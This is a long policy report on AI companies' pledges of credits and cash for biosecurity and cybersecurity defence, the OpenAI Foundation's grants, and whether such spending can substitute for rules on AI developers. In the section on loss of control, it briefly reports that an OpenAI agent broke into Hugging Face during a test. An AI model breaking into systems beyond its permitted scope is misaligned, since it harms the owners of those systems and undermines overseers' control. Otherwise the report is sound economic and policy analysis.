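| Google DeepMind | joint research and possible access to its models; no sum stated |
| Basecamp Research, a British biology company | its models and expertise; no sum stated |

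In *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) pointed out that none of the companies' share is cash and that the announcement named no director, site or start date. The announcement also didn't specify what period the government's money covers.

The lab may struggle to use so many credits. If it employed 200 people and had five years to spend the full £200 million, each person would have to use £200,000 of AI a year at list price. Some biological research needs enormous amounts of computing, and a team that uses AI agents to test thousands of designs could use up a large allowance. But those designs would then need laboratory tests, which the lab would have to fund from its £100 million or from other donors, including the philanthropists the government hopes to attract.

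The lab will also advise Britain's medicines regulator on rules for drugs designed with AI. Its researchers would rely on models from companies that hope to sell AI to drug makers. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee but has not yet named its members. Clear rules on the companies' role would be useful from the start, as they were at SecureBio.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

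Anthropic's support for the UK lab is its largest identifiable contribution to biological defence. A separate program gives scientists free use of its models, and in July the company opened a round for research on rare diseases (Anthropic, 2026). That work may help patients, but it should not be counted as protection against pandemics.

Google DeepMind will give the UK lab its scientists' time and will "look to provide" access to its models, a looser promise than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a biosecurity grant or credit program on a similar scale.

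All three also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with OpenAI. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects across biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One project, at the California Institute of Technology, uses AI to detect proteins that mimic dangerous ones. Only part of the $5 million went to biosecurity, and it is hard to tell from the total how much any one company paid.

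The companies have backed legal controls on materials. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws that require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. Such a law would cost AI companies almost nothing, and it could do more than a grant because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

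### The layers with little support

Detection and medicine receive most of the support with a published value.

| Layer | Support from AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|
| Controls on materials | free use of GPT-Rosalind for Fourth Eon; support for a screening law |
| Early detection | part of Valthos's $30 million; $17.2 million for SecureBio; part of the credits for the UK lab |
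| Protective equipment and clean air | no named cash award; projects may apply to use GPT-Rosalind |
| Vaccines and treatments | part of Red Queen Bio's $15 million; free use of GPT-Rosalind for Livermore, Johns Hopkins and CEPI; part of the credits for the UK lab |

Small sums could strengthen controls on materials. IBBIS, a Swiss foundation, makes a screening tool called commec that DNA companies in the United States, Europe and China have adopted. One of IBBIS's technical leads asked for money on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, to help fill a full-time post persuading more companies to use the tool. The lead wrote that nobody was doing this work full-time and that four people worked on the tool, some part-time.

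The gap in protective equipment and clean air is more serious, because these have to protect people until a vaccine is ready. Even if CEPI meets its 100-day goal, infections that double every four days could double 25 times in that period, growing from a single case to more than 30 million. People would slow the spread by changing their behaviour well before then, but nurses, power workers and food suppliers would still have to go to work and would need respirators and safer air.

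Some of the technology also needs basic testing. Far-UVC is a form of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in occupied rooms. Laboratory studies have shown that it works on surfaces and artificial droplets, but researchers know less about how it works on the more complex droplets that people breathe and cough out. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) describes a study at the center that will test far-UVC on influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity made the award.

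AI companies have a reason to favour the other layers. Their models can search genetic data and suggest drugs, but they can't manufacture masks or fit lamps in a hospital ceiling. A company can reasonably offer what it is good at if somebody else pays for the rest. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to, and Zaremba listed protective equipment and indoor air among its priorities. Some of its unnamed grants may already fund them.

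## How large the contributions are

Since 2024, AI companies have pledged about $1.4 billion in credits, model access and technical help for defensive work, but less than $50 million in cash grants. OpenAI's pledge to essential services makes up about two-thirds of the combined sum. The OpenAI Foundation has separately announced more than $130 million in cash.

| Contributor | Form | Pledged | Known to be paid or used | Period |
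|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | model access, training and support for essential services | $1 billion | no figure | Sept 2026 to March 2027 |
| OpenAI | other credits and support for cyber defence | up to $28 million | no figure | from Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI | credits for the UK biosecurity lab | £100 million | no figure | not stated |
| OpenAI | policy grants | $1 million in cash, up to $1 million in credits | no figure | from Aug 2026 |
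| OpenAI | equity in Valthos and Red Queen Bio | part of $45 million | OpenAI's part not public | Oct to Nov 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | cash grants for resilience | more than $130 million | no separate figure | from June 2026 |
| Anthropic | credits for Glasswing, open-source defenders, and state and local governments | up to $150 million | no figure | from April 2026 |
| Anthropic | credits and support for the UK biosecurity lab | up to £100 million | no figure | not stated |
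| Anthropic | cash for open-source security | $4 million | $4 million, by its own account | 2026 |
| Google | cash for fact-checking or media literacy | €25 million | €25 million, by its own account | by 2024 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | cash for AI education | $2 million | at least part | from May 2024 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | cash for open-source security | $12.5 million | no figure | from March 2026 |
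| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | credits for DARPA's contest | $1.3–1.9 million | about $79,000 in the final's scored round | 2024 to 2025 |

The totals use exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. They exclude the equity because other investors supplied much of the $45 million. They may also count some money twice. OpenAI's $28 million consists of $17 million for open-source security, $1 million offered after the July attacks on water utilities, and $10 million in credits for cyber defence, which Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* dates to February 2026. The $10 million could be part of the $17 million. Anthropic's $4 million could likewise include its share of the joint $12.5 million.

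The total excludes Nvidia's $250 million of computing for UK AI safety research because it supports research rather than defence. It excludes the AI Safety Fund for the same reason, since most of the fund's latest projects study AI models. The Frontier Model Forum says the fund holds over $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists.

DARPA's contest is the only program in the table with a published figure for credits used, at $79,000. The total across all the programs must be far higher, since Glasswing's partners could not have found thousands of flaws without using Anthropic's model heavily. But nobody outside the companies can say whether recipients have used a tenth of the $1.4 billion or most of it.

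Adding up pledges also favours companies that state a dollar value for their help. Google built OSS-Fuzz, runs Big Sleep and sends fixes to open-source projects, and Microsoft repairs software that much of the world uses. Neither has announced a dollar value for this work, so both look less generous than OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps unfairly.

### What credits cost the company

A company that gives away credits pays only for the computing that recipients use:

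Cost to the giver = face value × share used × (cost of serving ÷ list price)

A contribution's face value is the announced amount, and its cost of serving is what the company spends to run the model for the recipient, mainly on chips and electricity.

As an illustration, suppose a company pledges £100 million in credits. Recipients use 60% of them, and serving a request costs the company 30% of its list price. The recipients have used £60 million of credits, and the company has spent 30 pence on each pound of that, or £18 million in all. Both percentages are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them:

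| Share used | Cost of serving as a share of list price | Cost of a £100 million pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | £6 million |
| 60% | 30% | £18 million |
| 90% | 50% | £45 million |

On the same assumptions, the companies' $1.4 billion would cost them between about $90 million and $650 million, with a middle figure of about $260 million.

Training and technical support have to be valued separately from credits, because the company pays engineers' salaries in full. If OpenAI spent its whole $1 billion on credits, the cost under the middle assumptions would be $180 million. If it spent $200 million of that on engineers and the rest on credits, the cost would be $344 million. OpenAI has not published the split, which makes this pledge, its largest, the hardest to value.

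The cost of serving a free request depends on how busy the company's computers are. On chips that would otherwise sit idle, the request costs little more than the electricity. If paying customers are waiting for capacity, each free request displaces a sale, so its cost is close to the list price.

Anthropic also sets the list price. At Glasswing's prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a scan that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 uses $50 of credits, so $100 million would pay for two million such scans. If Anthropic halved its prices, credits for the same amount of computing would total only $50 million.

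A company can make money on a service it sells at a discount. OpenAI offers verified government bodies its Daybreak Blue service at half price. If usage with a list price of $100 costs OpenAI $30 to serve, the customer pays $50 and OpenAI earns $20 on a sale that it could describe as a $50 subsidy. The discount costs OpenAI $50 only if the customer would otherwise have paid full price. Adding such discounts to free access as if both were the same kind of gift would be misleading.

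### What credits are worth to the recipient

If a recipient can buy the same service on the open market, credits for it are worth at most their face value in cash, and often less, because the recipient could spend cash on the service or on something it needs more. A small utility that would have spent $5,000 on AI gains less than $100,000 in value from $100,000 in credits, and it may not have anyone with time to use them.

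Restricted models such as Mythos and GPT-Rosalind are an exception, since a recipient could not simply buy the same access with cash.

The benefit to everyone else can be larger or smaller than either figure. A few dollars of computing might find a serious flaw in a program that billions of people use, or it might produce a false report that takes a volunteer maintainer an afternoon to reject. The maintainer's time would not appear in anyone's accounts.

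### The OpenAI Foundation's commitments

Cash grants are much easier to value, and most of the identifiable cash comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which for years gave away very little. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses in 2018, when it still ran OpenAI's operations, and $3.3 million in 2019, after those moved into a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and granted $7.6 million.

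Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board then urged OpenAI to give its nonprofit far more resources. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with control of the company and a large stake in it. The Foundation granted about $41 million that year. Nearly all of this was a single $40.5 million round for 208 community groups, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then.

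OpenAI's restructuring came with a promise of $25 billion for two programs, one on health and one on AI resilience. Two months later, the Associated Press (2025) noted that OpenAI had not said how quickly it would give out the money. The promise also included no split between the programs, so the resilience program could receive half of the money or a small fraction.

In March 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor wrote that this "includes early investments" towards the $25 billion commitment. The rest goes to jobs and community programs, which are outside that commitment, although some coverage treated the full $1 billion as its first instalment.

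The Foundation seems to be keeping to its schedule. In December 2026 the New York Times obtained its latest tax filing. A Chinese report on the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), states that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Both amounts are far more than the $41 million of the year before.

Most of the money the Foundation has announced is for purposes other than resilience. The health money consists of $100 million that Zaremba said the Foundation had announced in April and the $125 million that Mahajan and Trefethen described for scientific datasets. Siddarth and Zaremba write in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the jobs program began with $250 million. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million, including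 a legal aid office, a jazz workshop and local newsrooms. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that this fund counts towards the $1 billion.

| Program | Announced for 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | 38% |
| Health and life sciences | more than $225 million | 34% |
| AI resilience | more than $130 million | 20% |
| Community groups | $50 million | 8% |
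| Total | more than $655 million | 100% |

The approved grants exceed these announcements by about $345 million. Some of the difference may be resilience grants that the Foundation has not made public, so resilience's true share could be well above 20%. If most of the difference went to health, the share could be below 20%.

Even the resilience money is not all for defence. Some of it is for research on how chatbots affect teenagers, which may be valuable but does not prevent attacks on targets such as water supplies. If the program's four areas received equal amounts, about $65 million of the $130 million would go to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

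The health and resilience announcements add up to about $355 million, or 1.4% of the $25 billion the Foundation has promised. At $355 million a year, it would take about 70 years to give the full amount. The Foundation is still building up its staff and will probably give more in later years, but its promise has no timetable, so nobody can say in a given year that it has fallen behind.

### Whether the Foundation's grants are industry money

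The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Νιάκα's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that the nonprofit began 2025 with only $14 million available, and that its stake has probably gained value since the end of that year because OpenAI raised money at higher valuations during 2026.

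The case for calling this industry money is strong, because the Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI and their boards overlap. If a new law on AI developers reduced OpenAI's value, the Foundation would have less to give away.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants do not come out of OpenAI's budget. To turn its stake in the company into cash, the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive a payment from OpenAI. If it sells shares to another investor, that investor supplies the cash and OpenAI's spending stays the same. The stake was also not simply a gift from OpenAI. It resulted partly from long negotiations over the company's restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal power over the company.

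The grants should therefore count as industry money when judging who has influence over the recipients, but not when measuring how much of its income OpenAI gives up, so the Foundation has its own row in the table.

The $130 million for resilience is less than a tenth of 1% of the Foundation's $167 billion. The Foundation can't spend all of that at will, because selling a large block of shares quickly could lower their price, but it could give several times as much to resilience without noticeably reducing its endowment.

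### Compared with the companies' revenue

The share of revenue a company gives measures its effort. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion. OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion within six months, so the fair comparison is with six months of revenue, or about $25 billion.

At face value, the $1 billion pledge equals 4% of that revenue, which would be a serious effort for any company. Under the middle assumptions for credits, it would cost OpenAI $180 million, or 0.7%. The 4% figure would be right if every recipient would otherwise have paid full price, because OpenAI would lose $1 billion in sales. Many intended recipients are small utilities and nonprofits that would have bought little or nothing, so the true figure is probably much closer to 0.7%, plus the cost of staff.

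Some credits also bring in business. Software companies often give new customers free use in the hope that they will become paying customers. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was launching its newest cybersecurity models on Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, with up to $25 million in credits. These credits may be part of the $1 billion or separate from it, and the table excludes them.

Capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, is a poorer yardstick. Comparing grants with it reveals little about a company's generosity, because a data centre, unlike a grant, can earn back its cost. A company might reasonably spend a hundred times as much on data centres as on grants. The comparison does show how fast a company is building its capacity to train and run stronger models, and the need for defence may grow with that capacity.

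Lobbying and political donations are a better comparison, because they are a choice about how to influence AI's effects on society and companies pay for them in cash. They should be compared with cash grants, not credits at list price. OpenAI's identifiable cash grants since 2024 total at most about $13 million, assuming it supplied the whole AI education fund and all of the open-source grant except Amazon's share. It also pays for engineers in Patch the Planet. If OpenAI spent more than about $13 million on influencing AI law over the same period, it spent more cash on shaping the rules than on grants for defence.

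Such a comparison has to separate lobbying for binding rules, such as mandatory testing, from lobbying against them. OpenAI, for example, has moved towards supporting binding rules. The comparison should exclude money spent on lobbying over tax or copyright law. It should list donations by executives and investors separately, since the company does not control them.

### Compared with public spending

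Company contributions are best compared with government money when both fund the same project. Companies supplied 4% to 6% of the prizes and credits in DARPA's contest. They appear to supply two-thirds of the total for the UK's biosecurity lab, with up to £200 million in credits and support alongside £100 million of public money.

If the companies contributed only credits, these would cost them £36 million under the middle assumptions, and the government would be paying almost three-quarters of the combined £136 million.

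Stan reports that the government announced the lab as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security. The package includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models. The companies' contribution to the lab equals up to a third of the package at face value, and about 6% on the middle assumptions.

A national cybersecurity or biodefence budget is a less suitable comparison. Much of a cybersecurity budget protects the government's own networks, and biodefence spending covers natural outbreaks and hostile states as well as people who misuse AI. An AI company's full share could therefore be only a tiny percentage of either budget. These budgets are more useful for showing who pays for most of a country's defences and what would happen if that money disappeared.

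### Compared with what is needed

A contribution's share of the need measures whether there is enough money to do the job. It can be low even when a company's effort is high, and vice versa. A company might give 10% of its revenue to a problem that needs ten times as much, or solve a smaller problem with an hour's revenue.

The backlog of open-source flaws may be one of the smaller problems. Suppose, for illustration, that each flaw takes a skilled engineer two days to check and repair, at $1,000 a day. Clearing the 4,458 flaws reported by Anthropic in November's backlog would cost about $9 million, and keeping up with the 126 added each week would cost another $13 million a year.

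That makes $22 million, compared with the $12.5 million to $16.5 million in cash that the companies have announced for open-source security. At its current rate, OpenAI takes in $22 million in revenue about every four hours. The estimate could easily be several times too low, because Anthropic has yet to report tens of thousands of findings and other people are searching the same code. Even so, a fairly small amount of cash spent on the right people might do more for these projects than a much larger sum in credits.

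Physical equipment is more expensive. If 5,000 small water utilities each needed $200,000 (both numbers are again invented) for new controllers, a separate network and an engineer's time, the bill would be $1 billion. OpenAI's pledge has the same face value, but OpenAI has offered model access, training and support, not controllers, so most of the equipment would remain unbought.

The cost of preparing for a pandemic is even harder to compare with the companies' contributions. A national plan has to cover vaccine factories, respirator stockpiles, hospital capacity and a detection network, most of which a country would want even if AI did not exist. It would be fairer to judge AI companies against the extra cost that comes from AI making attacks easier than against the total cost, but estimating that extra cost requires knowing how much AI raises the risk, which is disputed.

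Whether the country has enough protection is a separate question, which depends on whether the full cost is covered, regardless of who pays. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million for SecureBio, for instance, pays for only a small part of one of the four layers of biological defence.

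## Whether defensive spending can stand in for rules on developers

A country could pay for all the defences it needs and still have good reason to regulate AI developers. Resilience makes upstream rules unnecessary only if four premises are true:

1. Defences can cover the main threats from AI.
2. They can be in place before a dangerous capability spreads beyond a few developers.
3. Somebody will pay for them voluntarily.
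4. They work without any restriction on who can use the models.

The complement claim requires much less, only that defences reduce some of the harm that rules fail to prevent.

### Which threats defences can cover

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three ways to limit harm once many people have a dangerous capability. Society can reduce its dangerous use, block the harm when somebody does use it, or limit the damage that follows. If a power grid were the target, for example, the threat of prison could deter some attackers, network defences could keep others away from the controls, and engineers could restore power quickly after an attack.

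There is little evidence of how well defensive measures work against AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

Supporters of the substitution claim can answer that defences don't have to be perfect. They only have to be good enough that a rule on developers would add very little. What a rule adds in a year is roughly

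Harm prevented = N × r × (1 − d) × H

where N is the number of attacks people would attempt without the rule, r the share of those attempts that the rule prevents, d the share of the remaining attempts that defences stop, and H the harm from each attack that succeeds.

Suppose people would attempt 100 attacks a year and a rule on developers would prevent half of those attempts. If defences stop 90% of any attempts made, the rule prevents five successful attacks a year. If they stop 99%, it prevents one every two years. Better defences therefore make the rule less valuable. Still, an extra successful attack every two years may be tolerable if it is a bank fraud, but certainly not if it causes a pandemic.

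The case for relying on resilience is weakest for harm that begins with the AI system itself. Helen Toner makes one of the best-known arguments for resilience in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but she limits it to misuse by people. She writes that society has often adapted to the misuse of powerful tools but has no experience with machines more capable than their makers.

Some defences would still help. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, better security at Hugging Face might have stopped it, as it might have stopped a human intruder. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* also uses loss of control as one of its three examples. But outsiders can't correct a model's training or switch off a test inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk depends on how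 carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

One could rescue the premise by claiming only that defensive spending can replace rules meant to prevent misuse. Developers would still need rules on keeping control of their models, and those rules would include many of the same tests.

### How long a capability stays with a few developers

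Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because reproducing a capability takes less computing power over time. The first model to reach a given level of ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but Toner says the same ability can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until any large plot of land held enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people while becoming less effective. She therefore rejects permanent attempts to keep a dangerous capability from spreading but supports short delays.

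In software security, the buffer now seems to be less than a year. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On twelve security benchmarks, open models tended to match the closed ones about eight months later (range 5.4 to 10 months). The study cites estimates of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI.

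Its estimates for actual tasks are a little longer. Open models took about ten months to match the first capable system at finding and confirming flaws, and about a year to reach expert level. Benchmarks may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. According to the study, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Glasswing's partners got Mythos, though that doesn't show the two were equally capable.

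Whether a defence arrives in time also depends on how much warning people had before the first model appeared:

Months exposed = D − (W + L)

Suppose a defence against an AI capability takes 24 months to build, there are six months of warning before the first developer reaches that capability, and everyone else has it eight months later. Society is then exposed for ten months. A rule that delays wide availability by four months reduces the exposure to six months. A rule can therefore be worth having even if it eventually fails, provided that people use the extra months to build defences.

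A software company with paid engineers can usually fix a known flaw well within eight months. Open-source maintainers would need almost four years to clear November's backlog at their current pace, and water utilities keep their controllers for decades. The timing premise therefore holds for large software companies' products but not for much of what people most need to protect.

Attackers are also getting faster at using published fixes. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* cites two cases in which AI turned a public fix into a working attack within hours, once with an open-weight model. It is less clear whether attacks in general have sped up. The study reports Mandiant's finding that the time to exploit a flaw has turned negative, meaning attacks tend to come first. But it also reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attacked by the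 day of disclosure has stayed flat.

Defenders may have one lasting advantage, because they can use the newest model against attackers who have last year's. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. Mosk adds that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the two sides' relative capabilities. A newer model can find a flaw sooner, but that doesn't help a utility that hasn't installed last year's fix.

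In biology, the buffer may have started some time ago. OpenAI wrote of Deep Research, its system from early 2025, that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had begun. If it lasts two years, it is almost over. Much of the protective equipment and air cleaning that would be needed is not in place. In September, after scientists had shown that AI can help produce novel viruses, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there was still time to build layered defences before AI's ability to help make weapons becomes undeniable or somebody demonstrates it in an attack.

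Toner acknowledges the limits of her strategy. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

### Why voluntary spending falls short

A defence that protects everyone gives the company that pays for it only part of the benefit. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that spending x on defence produces a total benefit of

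2a√x

where a measures how effective the spending is. The square root means that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The benefit of one more dollar is a/√x. Society should keep spending until that extra benefit falls to exactly one dollar, which happens when x = a².

A company that captures only a share s of the benefit gains s × a/√x from its next dollar of spending. It stops spending when that gain falls to one dollar, at x = s²a². It therefore spends s² times the amount that would be best for society.

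If a is 10 and the amounts are in millions, society would want to spend $100 million for a benefit of $200 million. A company that captures 10% of the benefit would spend only $1 million. That would produce a benefit of $20 million, of which the company would receive $2 million.

| Share of benefit the company captures | Spending, compared with what society would want | Benefit, compared with what society would want |
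|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

Nobody knows the true value of s, the share of the benefit a company captures, and the exact shortfall depends on the assumption that the benefit grows with the square root of spending. If it grew with the fourth root instead, a company capturing 10% of the benefit would spend about 5% of the ideal amount, which is more than the 1% under the square root but still far too little.

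Adding companies doesn't solve the problem. If five companies each capture 10%, none has a reason to spend more once total spending reaches 1% of the ideal. If all five agreed to act together, they would capture 50% and spend 25% of the ideal. This is a good argument for joint pledges, but each company would still save money by leaving the others to pay.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found a related problem with the safety of the models themselves. Tsoy modelled one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally pushed the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the developer could invest too little because it did not receive the full value of its own improvements. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts,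 made the same point, blaming "privatized profits but socialized harms".

Companies do spend more than this model predicts if they have other reasons to contribute. Four forces raise their share of the benefit, but each also influences what they buy:

- Sales reward defences that use the company's own models. They give an AI developer little reason to pay for respirators or new pumps.
- Reputation rewards a large announcement. A pledge in credits at list price can earn as much praise as cash that costs the company several times more.
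- Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm that a court could trace to its model. It does less to encourage general defences.
- Fear of regulation can persuade companies to show that they are already acting responsibly. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, developers can lose a flagship product with little warning.

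If these forces tripled a company's share from 10% to 30%, its spending would rise ninefold, but only to 9% of what society would want. Fear of regulation is one reason developers pay for defence, and legislators would remove that reason if they accepted the substitution claim and promised to leave developers alone.

That fear may not be very strong in Washington anyway. In September, *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, took a similar view in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* and said fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

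Potential victims will pay for some defences themselves. A bank that gets 90% of the benefit of protecting its own accounts would spend 81% of the ideal amount. A small water utility has good reason to protect itself but may not have the money. A volunteer who maintains free software gets almost none of the benefit of securing it.

Governments could pay for the rest, as they pay for fire brigades. That would make the funding premise true in a sense, since no law would compel developers to contribute. But taxpayers would then cover part of the cost of private products, and would have to keep doing so even when budgets are tight. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* says that some adaptation will happen by default, but that adapting enough will take deliberate action and considerable investment.

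### Defences that depend on holding a model back

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start because Anthropic withheld Mythos from everyone else. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same code on the same day. Anthropic described what its partners had gained as an "asymmetric advantage". In its May update, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If another developer released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone could soon exploit flawed software far more cheaply.

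The best-known example of AI strengthening defence therefore also shows the value of limiting access, which rules on developers can require. OpenAI's programs for vetted security teams and biologists depend on similar limits.

Voluntary limits on access work only if every developer with a comparable model adopts them. Anthropic restricted access without a law requiring it, and other developers might do the same. But Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models soon, and a single unrestricted release would end everyone's head start. A competitor that is behind on sales may be strongly tempted to release early.

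Limits on access also hurt defenders. Mosk points out that if developers keep giving their best models first to selected firms in selected countries, a country's software security will depend partly on whether it has access to them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for open release because it lets defenders anywhere adapt a model to their needs and respond quickly. It adds that this lowers overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain the new capability.

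Many defences don't depend on secrecy. A respirator filters a virus regardless of which AI model helped design the virus, and putting an old controller on a separate network protects it from attackers whatever AI they use. The premise is true for these defences, but not for those whose value comes from finding a weakness before an attacker does. Most of the support the companies have pledged goes to this second kind.

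### Political cover

A defensive program can also weaken the case for rules just by existing. Before his team accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to detect pandemics earlier, Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio worried that AI companies might feel safer and relax their own safeguards while the danger was still unacceptably high. His largest concern was that the grant might give OpenAI political cover. The company could point to the grant as proof that it was doing something, which could reduce the pressure to take more expensive steps that would do more good.

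Kaufman accepted the money because he expected its direct benefit to be much larger than any harm from making companies less cautious. The grant will help people notice an attack sooner, but it won't prevent most of the damage, and it addresses only one of several ways to cause large-scale biological harm. A company would be foolish to drop its safeguards because of it. Kaufman also thought that reputation, legal risk and conscience pushed companies towards caution much more strongly than one grant could push them away from it. If he believed the opposite, he reasoned, he should support work that visibly increases danger to frighten others into acting, which seemed to him a terrible idea.

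Suppose a law on AI developers would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, and the political cover from the grant makes legislators one percentage point less likely to pass it. The expected loss is $100 million, almost six times the size of the grant. The grant is still worth making if earlier detection prevents more than $100 million of expected harm. That is plausible for a system that might detect a pandemic early, but much less so for a program that produces little besides an announcement.

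Kaufman's reassurance depends partly on legal pressure, so it would be weaker in a country that had given up on regulating developers. He asked people not to accept the grant as an excuse, and he considers advocacy for thoughtful AI regulation even more important than pressure on individual companies, because no company gains by slowing down alone. He also said that a world in which physical defences fully replaced model safeguards would be fantastic, but that reaching it would take a lot of work.

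In its policy statements since June, OpenAI has asked for binding rules as well as resilience, which is some evidence against his fear. A legislator or trade association could still cite the grant to argue against such rules.

### The case for putting resilience first

The best argument for prioritising resilience starts from the expectation that capable models will spread regardless of the law. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected part and write that it "must become central".

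The history of export controls supports skeptics of rules on developers. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

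Controlling nuclear weapons took great effort, even with a good chokepoint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce those controls to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but a copied AI model needs nothing comparable.

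Defences avoid this problem because they work whichever model an attacker has. They also protect against natural pandemics and ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Limits on models, by contrast, can obstruct researchers and defenders who would use those models well.

This is a strong case for spending much more on resilience and for doubting any plan that depends on keeping a capability secret for decades. It is a much weaker case against testing, because a test can be useful without keeping a model secret. If a test shows that a new model can help a novice attack a power grid, operators learn what they will face when open models catch up. Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities for this reason. A rule requiring such tests, and requiring developers to share the results with defenders, would make resilience more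 effective.

Kapoor and colleagues also don't claim that resilience can replace rules on AI developers. They criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, but accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

### Amodei's rules and Sacks's objection

Amodei wants to gain that time through law. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay proposed binding legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

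He also suggested that government should be able to block the training or release of a model, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Amodei doesn't propose a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He also doesn't want the new rules to replace other protections. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but doubts that Anthropic's own standards are high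 enough.

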